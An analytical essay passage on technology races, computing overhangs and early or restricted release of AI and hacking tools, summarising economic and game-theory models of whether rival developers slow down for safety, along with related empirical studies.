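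Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's work would speed up all three and endanger them equally. In the model, they slow down to the pace of the common rule. This is the extreme case of an easily copied technology, with a copying lag of zero. Real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the reason to race. Immediate publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

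### Haste and quality in science

A competitor might speed up without lowering the quality of its work, for example by working longer hours or hiring more people. Testing whether racing lowers quality in practice requires a field where people race and where someone can measure the quality of their work separately from its importance.

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studies such a field, structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, using measures that include resolution, the level of detail the experiment could detect. The archive also records when work on each structure progressed, so Hill and Stein could see when several teams were working on the same protein.

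They expected the most important proteins to attract the most competition. They measured a protein's importance by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, based on what scientists knew before anyone had solved it, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers on it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

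The promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to around the 25th percentile.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain why quality falls with importance. Hill and Stein's results changed little when they tried to adjust for difficulty. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to add a wide variety of structures to the archive. These scientists care less about being first, and publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as much with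 importance in these groups as in others. It fell less, which suggests that competition causes at least part of the decline.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they described projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how promising or competitive the projects seemed. The researchers expected more competition for promising projects. When they thought a project was very competitive, they said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Survey answers may differ from what people do in a laboratory, but these agree with the evidence from the archive.

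The prize for winning doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though they received less attention.

These findings matter to the case for releasing a flawed technology early, because a race can produce flaws that a team working alone would have found and fixed. People who make that case tend to take the flaws as given. A scanner might be buggy because its makers skipped two months of testing to beat a rival, who may have skipped the same tests. The public then gets a worse scanner only slightly sooner than it could have had a reliable one.

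In structural biology, later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a whole new experiment, which cost more than doing the work carefully the first time would have. Hill and Stein estimate that, at about $120,000 per structure, scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

The comparison with dangerous technology has limits. Hill and Stein measured how well a structure fits the data, and a bad fit is unlikely to hurt anyone directly. The risk of losing customers or paying damages over a faulty product also gives a company a reason to test, and a scientist rushing to publish may not face that risk. Later work can correct a poor protein structure, but a better scanner doesn't undo the break-ins that the first one failed to prevent.

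## Building early while the technology is weak

A team with no rivals has no reason to rush, but it might still want to build its scanner now. It could argue that a scanner built this year will be weak, while one that somebody builds in fifteen years might be powerful from its first day. This argument doesn't depend on a first-mover advantage, but the team would need a reason to think that late inventions start out stronger, and some confidence that building the weak version early won't bring the strong one forward by much.

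### Scarce computing and sudden growth

The clearest statement of the argument is about AI, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). Shulman and Sandberg start from a popular forecast that computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would write human-level AI for them within another twenty years. They then consider what would follow if the software turned out to be the hard part.

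In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg gives reasons to think it might. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He also doubts that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, because some discoveries have to wait for others.

Suppose one human-level AI needs a computer that costs $1 billion in 2030, and the price halves every two years. If somebody finds the right software in 2030, a project with $1 billion can run one copy. The same money buys two copies in 2032 and four in 2034, so the AI workforce grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. If nobody finds the software until 2050, the project can run about 1,000 copies on the first day and set them all to designing better AI.

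The overhang is the computing power behind those extra copies. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and gradual.

AI that arrives early may advance less gradually than this suggests, because it could also improve its own software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress might keep accelerating even without new hardware. Better algorithms let the same machines do more experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubled every six months, a computer that could run one copy of an AI in 2030 could run sixteen by 2032.

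It is also hard to tell whether computing is scarce in the relevant sense. Fortune (2025) reported Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them, which sounds like Sandberg's early case. But AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang by how much hardware people could divert to powerful AI once the software exists, and a company can divert chips that it is using to serve customers. A company with no spare chips might therefore have a great many the day after a breakthrough.

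An early success could even create an overhang of computing power. Li (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve, notes that many far-reaching technologies attracted too much investment, as canals and railways did in the nineteenth century. If a weak AI sets off a data-centre boom that then collapses, whoever makes the next breakthrough will have plenty of cheap computing power.

### Whether delays end in leaps

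If holding a technology back lets an overhang build up, progress should leap forward when the delay ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for such leaps. In such a case, an outside event such as a war or a ban would interrupt progress while the technology's main inputs kept improving, and progress would then return rapidly to the old trend.

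No case fitted well. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and made little progress until 1963. Drivers then began using jet engines, which engineers had developed for military aircraft, and the record rose very quickly for two years. It didn't quite regain its earlier trend before stalling again. Few people spend much money on land speed records, so developers of a more important technology might have adopted jet engines sooner. A discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers the American navy between the world wars as another partial case, but a navy's size depends more on international politics than on shipbuilding technology.

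AI Impacts suggests several reasons why leaps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and American rules on recombinant DNA are still stricter than before the 1974 moratorium. Investors and students leave a field that has been stopped once, because it might be stopped again. Suppliers also lose a customer, which matters for AI because it is one of the main markets for advanced chips. AI Impacts received the objection that AI may be unusual because its bottleneck may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI.

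These cases are better evidence about bans than about late discoveries. The sudden arrival that Shulman and Sandberg describe follows a long wait for a missing idea, and the search excluded such cases. One of the excluded cases, fibre-optic cable, seems closer to their scenario. Progress paused because the next generation of cable needed three changes to work together, then caught up with the old trend once engineers had made all three.

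### OpenAI's case for early release

OpenAI used the overhang argument in 2023 to explain why many of its staff preferred AGI to come soon and develop slowly. It also said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that releasing weaker versions would reduce the number of problems that society has only one chance to get right. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company later saw AGI as a series of steady improvements it could learn from, and notes that this view fits its commercial strategy.

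OpenAI's later statement *Built for broad benefit* compares AI with cars, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, including seatbelts. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because American law didn't require seatbelts in new cars until 1968, 60 years after Ford began selling the Model T.

In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely points out that Altman was reportedly trying to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips, which is inconsistent with building AGI soon in order to keep the overhang small. Plentiful chips could make AGI arrive both sooner and more suddenly. In an online discussion of the article, one defender replied that computing will get cheaper anyway, so any pause in AI research would end in dangerously rapid catch-up. That may be a reason not to pause, but it doesn't justify making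 chips even cheaper.

The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objects that a company that wanted society to adjust gradually would release one system and wait until people had adapted before releasing the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

Astral Codex Ten also presents what it considers the stronger argument behind OpenAI's position. Suppose a careful company is two years ahead. If it pauses for two years once AI becomes dangerous, instead of now, researchers get two more years to study the systems that worry them rather than harmless chatbots. This works only if the company can keep its lead until then and is willing to give it up. Astral Codex Ten doubts both, since several companies had comparable language models within months of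 OpenAI's, and a company with a lucrative lead may prefer to sell more products.

Researchers also had plenty left to learn from the weaker systems. One safety researcher, commenting on a draft of OpenAI's statement, thought that if progress had stopped in 2023, people could have usefully spent many years studying how existing models worked.

### Agents and unused potential

Overhangs can involve things other than hardware. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, applied the argument to language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out a long task step by step with tools such as a web browser. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, a modest later investment in agents could suddenly make AI much more capable.

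Christiano also thought that agents were safer than a single powerful model doing the same work, because people can read the steps an agent takes and an agent can work with a weaker model. But he was reluctant to recommend speeding up agents on purpose. He mainly wanted researchers to publish what existing systems could and couldn't do, and he guessed, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of this would be five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

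A critic replied that agents wouldn't stay readable, because the quickest way to build a capable one might be to train the whole system by trial and error, rewarding it for success on complicated tasks. Such training needn't produce steps that anyone can follow. Developers have since relied heavily on it, though many agents still write out much of their reasoning.

With other technologies too, an early version gives people useful practice only if later versions work in a similar way. Hospitals that have learned to defend against a scanner that reads source code may be no better prepared for one that attacks a network from outside.

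### How much acceleration an early version can afford

An early version leaves society better prepared if it lengthens the response time, which is the time between the weak and strong versions. If a team brings the weak version forward by *a* years, and this brings the strong version forward by *s* years, the response time changes by *a* − *s* years. It gets longer if *s* is smaller than *a*.

People can also prepare before the weak version exists, though usually less well. Suppose society makes *b* units of preparation a year before the first version and *c* units a year after it. Releasing the weak version *a* years early means that preparation goes at the faster rate in those years, which gains *a*(*c* − *b*). Losing *s* years at the end costs *sc*. Total preparation therefore rises only if:

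a(c − b) > sc, or s < a(1 − b/c)

Suppose it is 2026, and the weak scanner would otherwise arrive in 2030 and the strong one in 2036. Suppose also that preparation goes twice as fast once the weak scanner exists (*b* = 1 and *c* = 2). The team could release the weak scanner in 2027, so *a* = 3.

| Plan | Strong version arrives | Response time | Total preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early release | 2036 | 6 years | 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 16 |
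| Early release, *s* = 1 | 2035 | 8 years | 1 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 17 |
| Early release, *s* = 2 | 2034 | 7 years | 1 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 15 |
| Early release, *s* = 3 | 2033 | 6 years | 1 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 |
| Early release, *s* = 4 | 2032 | 5 years | 1 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 |

If the team brings the strong scanner forward by more than a year and a half, society will be less prepared when it arrives. If *s* is 2, for example, the response time is a year longer than it would have been, but society loses the last two years of preparation.

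The result depends on how strongly people react. If they prepare four times as fast after the release, the limit rises to two and a quarter years. If they don't react at all, *b* equals *c* and any acceleration leaves society less prepared. For AI, Christiano expected a much stronger reaction than one of his critics did. He expected safety to receive 5% to 50% of total investment as the danger became clearer, while the critic expected 1% to 5%.

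If the team builds the scanner in 2027 and tells nobody, *a* is zero, because people outside the team can't react to something they haven't heard of. The team may still use it to build the strong version sooner. If a rival would have released an equally weak scanner six months later, *a* is only half a year, which leaves room for only three months of acceleration. The illustration also ignores any harm the weak version does. DeepNude, for example, harmed its victims even if it also improved preparations for better fakes.

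### ChatGPT and the date of the strong version

Much of the argument about *s* has concerned ChatGPT. One critic estimated that, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment. A reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* granted that figure but compared it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. By its estimate, an increase of 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it applied to a single year's investment. The reply added that ChatGPT had also sped things up in other ways.

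If two weeks were the whole effect, and society prepared twice as fast after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI would have needed to bring that reaction forward by just over four weeks to leave society better prepared.

Others thought the effect was much larger. A comment on OpenAI's statement argued that ChatGPT had "massively" accelerated the race and made it harder for companies to coordinate. Astral Codex Ten noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, though it suggested they were probably overreacting. A twelve-year acceleration would outweigh almost any benefit from an early warning. But forecasters may move a date forward because they have learned how capable AI already is, even if nothing has sped up its development.

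ChatGPT's defenders also argued that it caused a sensation because people had underestimated existing language models, and that another product would soon have shown them their mistake. If so, OpenAI deserves less of both the blame and the credit, in equal measure. If a competitor would have released something similar six months later, OpenAI brought forward the investment and alarm that followed by about six months.

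### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Christiano claims more generally that faster progress now tends to slow progress later, because researchers use up the easy improvements and then have to wait for more chips, money or newly trained colleagues. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, so powerful AI would arrive only half a day sooner. He thought any figure from zero to 0.9 of a day was reasonable.

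In the illustration, giving back half a day means *s* is half of *a*. The gains and losses from an early version then balance if preparation goes twice as fast after it appears. Christiano thought a day when AI is very powerful was probably worth about twice as much for safety work as a day in 2023, and often much more.

The claim can't be true of every kind of progress at once because, as Christiano points out, if every part of AI moved forward by a day, the strong version would arrive exactly a day sooner. He expected early gains in neglected areas to be offset the most later, because investment in those areas can grow quickly. He expected that speeding up AI by a day through better chips would bring the strong version forward by well over a day.

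There is little evidence from other technologies. One preliminary, unpublished analysis of progress in AI and other fields found that large advances did not change the later rate of improvement, but the researchers had little data and did no rigorous statistics. If the finding is correct, *s* equals *a*, and an early version always leaves society less prepared.

Christiano and some of his critics agreed that acceleration could be helpful early on but became harmful after some point. He thought the world would probably have been safer if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years before OpenAI did, but that by 2023 further acceleration was probably harmful. The critics put the turning point at about GPT-2. The illustration suggests why such a point might exist. Once one weak version has got people's attention, society is already preparing at close to the faster rate, so another weak version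 adds little.

### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly society should adopt a more productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. An industry that switches to the technology may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so it is usually best to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly, because they bear only part of the harm.

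Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the answer depends on how people learn about harms. If they discover harms only by using a technology, they learn nothing by waiting, and there is a case for adopting it faster to find the problems. The case is stronger if they can stop using it when something goes wrong.

An example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose 100 hospitals could let a scanner repair their software automatically. If it works, each hospital gains 1 a year. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would become obvious within the first year and cause each hospital using it to lose 10. If the hospitals could switch the scanner off at the first sign of trouble, each would lose only 1. The table gives the expected total over two years, assuming that hospitals abandon a flawed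 scanner as soon as they discover the flaw.

| Plan | Flaw costs 10 per hospital | Flaw costs 1 per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 adopt at once | −40 | 140 |
| Five try it first | 74 | 83 |
| All wait a year while a laboratory finds out | 80 | 80 |

When the damage from a flawed technology is hard to undo, a small trial is far better than adopting it everywhere. Waiting is better still if a laboratory can discover the flaw, but otherwise has no benefit. When the damage is easy to undo, adopting the technology everywhere at once is best.

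Neither paper shows that inventing a technology earlier is better, because both are about how fast people should adopt a technology that already exists. A team could accept Gans's argument for using a weak scanner widely and still have no reason to build it this year instead of in 2030. Learning from use also doesn't require everyone to have the technology, since the five hospitals in the trial learn as much about the flaw as all 100 would.

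### Restricted release

A team can also get some of the benefits of an early warning by giving the technology only to people who will use it for defence. Two AI developers tried this with hacking skills in 2026.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The model soon found serious flaws that people had missed for years, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities the model found.

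After a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could also build complete attacks. This head start helped them to the extent that they repaired their systems in that time, so a small hospital running old software that nobody maintains may have gained little.

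OpenAI instead offered two levels of access to a single model. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave the full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, while the public version refused advanced hacking requests. This lets a company sell a model for ordinary work without waiting for defenders to finish. The arrangement depends on people not getting around the refusals or stealing the model.

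A restricted release can raise *c*, the rate of preparation, without giving attackers the tool. It may also keep *s* smaller than a public release would, because rivals can't study the model's answers as easily. But rivals still learn from the announcement that such a model is possible, and the developer can still use the model to build the next one. A restricted release also gives fewer people direct experience of the danger, so people without access have to take the developer's word for it. The developer also decides who counts as a defender, and a company that gives its business partners a head start may be protecting both important software and its commercial interests.

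### Building the defence first

The team could also leave the scanner alone and work on defences first, following the policy of differential technological development. It might write a program that repairs common mistakes in code, or improve the backups that let a hospital recover quickly after a break-in.

In the illustration, suppose this work raises preparation before 2030 from 1 unit a year to 1.5 without changing either scanner's date. Total preparation is then 4 × 1.5 + 6 × 2 = 18, compared with 17 for the best early release in the table. If the work also teaches people enough about software flaws to bring the strong scanner forward by six months, the total falls to 17.

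This kind of spillover is common, because a program usually has to find a mistake before repairing it. Even a published repair can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't updated. Backups are safer in this respect, since knowing how to restore a hospital's records doesn't help anyone break into them.

Building defences first is also harder when nobody knows what the dangerous technology will look like. That was one of the better reasons for wanting a weak version early, since it might show which defences are worth building. This reason applies more to a technology with no close predecessor than to software security, where people already know many of the flaws they have to repair.

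Sometimes people can choose between different routes to the same ability. Sandberg suggested hastening brain emulation, the copying of a human brain's workings into a computer, so that it might arrive while computing was still scarce. He thought emulations might be easier to make friendly than other AI, and that society could start immediately by funding better brain scanning. But he saw that the plan could go wrong if neuroscience also turned out to be missing an idea, because the first emulation would then arrive when there was the same overhang of computing power.

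## How a slow leader changes the race

A team that built its scanner early might later slow down to give hospitals time to repair their software before better scanners arrive. How much time the team can give them depends on the size of its lead and on how its nearest rival reacts.

### The limit set by the lead

Suppose the team is six months ahead and both sides advance at the same speed. If the team stops, the rival catches up in six months. The frontier, meaning the most advanced version anybody has, doesn't move in that time, so it ends up six months behind where it would have been. If the team continues at half speed, the rival needs twelve months to catch up, and the frontier makes six months' progress in that time.

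| Leader's new speed | Rival draws level after | Progress at the frontier by then | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| 90% of full speed | 60 months | 54 months' worth | 6 months |

The delay is the same in every row. A leader with a lead of *L* months that slows to a fraction *k* of full speed stays ahead for *L*/(1 − *k*) months. Each month it gives up 1 − *k* months of progress, for a total of *L* months. So if the rival's pace doesn't change, a leader can choose when to use its lead, but the total delay can't exceed *L* months.

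A leader that stops can delay progress for longer if its rival depends on copying it. Suppose the rival advances at full speed while it has the team's scanner to learn from, but at only a third of that speed on its own. If the team stops for eighteen months, the rival catches up after six and makes four months' progress in the other twelve. The frontier is then fourteen months behind where it would have been if the team had continued. If the rival could only copy, the team could keep the frontier from advancing for as long as it chose.

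A leader's pause delays the technology less if it encourages the rival. Investors who had dismissed the rival might now give it money, and engineers might join it. If the rival then advances at one and a half times its old speed, it catches up with the leader after four months. After twelve months, the frontier is where it would have been if the leader had never paused, and from then on it is further ahead than it would have been. In Gan's model of three laboratories, by contrast, when one laboratory slowed down, its rivals also slowed a little.

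### How a lead affects effort

In the 1980s, economists studied how hard firms work in a patent race when one is ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that under some conditions even the smallest head start makes the other firms give up.

Suppose a patent is worth 300 to the firm that gets it and nothing to anyone else, and research costs 10 a month. Firm A needs five more months and firm B needs six. If B stays in the race, it will spend money and lose, so it drops out. A can then slow down. B knows that A could speed up again and still finish first, so B gains nothing by coming back.

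The outcome depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader. If the discovery is partly luck and B has a 4% chance each month of making it outright, a month's research is worth 0.04 × 300 = 12 to B and costs 10, so B keeps going even if A is more likely to win. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which firms respond to each other's progress. In such races a large lead tends to discourage the follower, while a small one makes both firms work harder.

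A leader that slows down may therefore turn a race it had already won into a close one. It can avoid this by keeping a large enough lead, or by staying able to speed up if a rival approaches. A leader that had publicly bound itself to go slowly regardless of what others did would lose the ability to speed up.

In the patent models, research endangers nobody, so a firm's only reason to hold back is to save money, and the public is usually worse off when it does. When a technology is dangerous, even selfish rivals share an interest in avoiding a disaster, because it could ruin them all.

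### Two firms and a moving threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this shared interest would make two profit-seeking firms slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety knowledge and institutions can handle. It rises as they improve, at a steady pace slower than the firms' top speed.

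There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, there is some chance each year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends on the capability already reached, so a firm that stops above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount with its rival's, so both earn more if they advance together.

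To illustrate the model's conditions with invented numbers, suppose a year's progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 40% and lowers its rival's by 20%, both as continuous rates. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If two equally advanced firms both follow the threshold and work at half speed for two years, each gives up one year's progress. Each firm loses 40% through its own slowness and gains 20% through its rival's, a net loss of 20%. In return, it avoids two years of danger, which is worthwhile if the danger is above 10% a year.

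Now suppose a leader is more than a year ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader follows the threshold for two years, it again avoids two years of danger, but it loses the full 40% because the rival's progress does not compensate it. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the danger is above 20% a year.

These two figures divide the possibilities into three cases. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to abandon on its own.

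| Equilibrium | If safety moves at half the firms' top speed | If safety moves at three quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, but not lasting pacing | Danger below 10% a year | Below 5% |
| Either racing or pacing | 10% to 20% | 5% to 10% |
| Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 20% | Above 10% |

In the middle row, the firms are in something like the trust game described earlier. With a danger of 15% and a discount rate of 25%, following the threshold together is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm, while racing is worth 5. Both would rather follow the threshold, but a firm that expects the other to race will race too.

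Below the lower figure, the firms race because racing is profitable for them, though it may be terrible for everyone else. At 5% a year, a disaster is more likely than not within fourteen years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms count only their own lost profits. If the firms also counted harm to other people, they would slow down at lower levels of danger.

In the pacing equilibrium, the lead no longer limits the delay as it did in the opening example. A leader at the threshold slows down while the follower catches up at full speed, and then both keep to the threshold together. The delay lasts because the follower holds back once it draws level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that expects the follower to keep racing would earn 0.3396 by waiting for it and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it doesn't wait. It would wait if it expected the follower to hold back after catching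 up.

An agreement to slow down is also easier to keep if the firms make it before they are far above the threshold. With the invented numbers and a danger of 15%, two equally advanced firms will stop if they are up to about eight months' progress above it. Beyond that, they would rather race, because stopping would mean waiting more than fifteen months for safety to catch up, earning no growth and still running the risk.

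### Progress that rivals can't see

The firms in the basic model see each other's progress immediately. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see only what their rivals have released. Each firm paces because it knows the other will start racing if it discovers cheating. But when firms see only releases, a firm that cheats can race unseen until its new models come out. By the time its rival responds, it is too far ahead to catch.

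The greater the danger, the more secrecy there can be between the firms before pacing fails. In the illustration, at a danger of 11% a year, the firms can keep pacing only if each sees the other's progress within about eight months. At 15%, they can keep pacing with a lag of up to four years, because racing is much less attractive. Above 20%, they can keep pacing with any lag, and below 10%, pacing fails even if the lag is very short.

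Outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models would shorten the lag. This helps most in the middle range, where firms would like to pace but don't trust each other, and doesn't help when firms would rather race.

If the firms care enough about future profits, they can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This cooperation benefits their shareholders but is more dangerous for everybody than following the threshold.

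The model's largest simplification is probably that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. OpenAI has argued that it learns most about safety from its most capable systems. If so, slowing the development of frontier systems would also slow progress on safety. But a pause could speed up that progress if companies moved their researchers to safety work. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is, while real companies might argue about that for months.

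### When caution costs speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms become safer only by waiting. In other models, each competitor chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

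When every team knows how able the others are, the leader's safety level is its lead in ability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.6. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so the second team has no reason to cut its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would undercut it and win.

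A careful team thus uses its lead to make its work safer. In this example, the leader still has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. With the same lead, the chance would be 70% if *e* were 1, and zero if *e* were 0.3 or less. A leader that lets its lead shrink for no good reason has less of it to use when safety matters, but making peace with its rivals can improve safety as much as a bigger lead.

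Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table shows results from their formulas for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, in a race where the most capable possible team could be fully safe and still score 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
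| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

A team that sees a rival close behind knows that taking a little less care could decide the race, but one that doesn't know where the teams stand has to allow for the chance that it would win easily anyway, in which case cutting safety would add risk for no gain.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that openness makes restraint easier. But Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact continuously, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can punish it. Openness should therefore help when rivals can respond to one of them speeding up, and may hurt when the race is so close to its end that they have no time to respond.

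### The laggard that still has a chance

A leader can also be careful by deploying a weaker version of the technology than it could build. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes two rival states that can each wait, deploy the strongest version they know how to make, or deploy a weaker one they understand better. The strongest version is more likely to win a lasting advantage, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

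In one set of examples, the strongest weapon a state can make has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a weapon one level below that has a 1% chance. Suppose the leader has reached the second level of knowledge and the laggard only the first. The laggard's strongest weapon is then a first-level one, which carries the 11% risk. If the laggard catches up, it can make a first-level weapon with a 1% risk.

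Because of this, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader when the laggard badly wants to avoid losing and its crude version has a reasonable chance of winning. If such a laggard is far behind, it gambles on the crude version, and the leader may take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard doesn't mind losing much, or its crude version has almost no chance, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

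A leader that slows down may therefore move the race through a dangerous middle stage, in which a rival that had no hope of winning begins to have some but doesn't yet know enough to be careful. Once the rival has caught up, it may take fewer risks. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help one side or the other. In their model, reducing hostility between the states never increases the risk, so it is a safer policy than trying to adjust the gap between them.

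They also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest versions if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% makes each deployment safer but leads to many more of them, so a disaster becomes more likely overall. A leader that pauses to do safety research and shares the results would want to be sure that the research made the technology much safer.

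### Careful and careless strategies over time

People may copy whoever seems to be doing well rather than calculate like the players in these models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of AI developers who meet in races and tend to imitate the strategies that earn more. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers advance faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

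Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the race is short enough that the final prize matters far more than what developers earn along the way. If all developers are unsafe, they finish sooner, which makes up for the setbacks as long as the probability of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. Above that, developers as a group would do better if they were all safe.

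Unsafe development keeps spreading well beyond that point because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Safe strategies prevail only when the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the population drifts towards an outcome that is worse for its own members, and Han and colleagues think regulation would help there. Developers who copy their opponent's last move make little difference in a short race, since the careful ones have fallen behind by the time they respond.

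If the race is long, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and careful developers do much better. A leader that can convince its rivals that the finish is far off may therefore find it easier to slow down. Announcing that a decisive breakthrough is two years away has the opposite effect. The model includes only developers' gains and losses, though, so risks that are worthwhile for developers in the model could still be bad for the public.

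### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other, and both chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round.

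The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. A winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the experiment.

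| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

People were no safer at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the prediction the researchers had registered before collecting any data. The researchers had also expected each person's taste for gambling to matter, but a test of it didn't predict unsafe choices. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10% version, in which people were somewhat less careful.

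People chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though they could lose everything. Each player had a strong reason to take one more risk than their opponent. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a company that is unsafe just once beats a rival that is always safe, and runs only a 10% risk. It can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both are always safe. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7.

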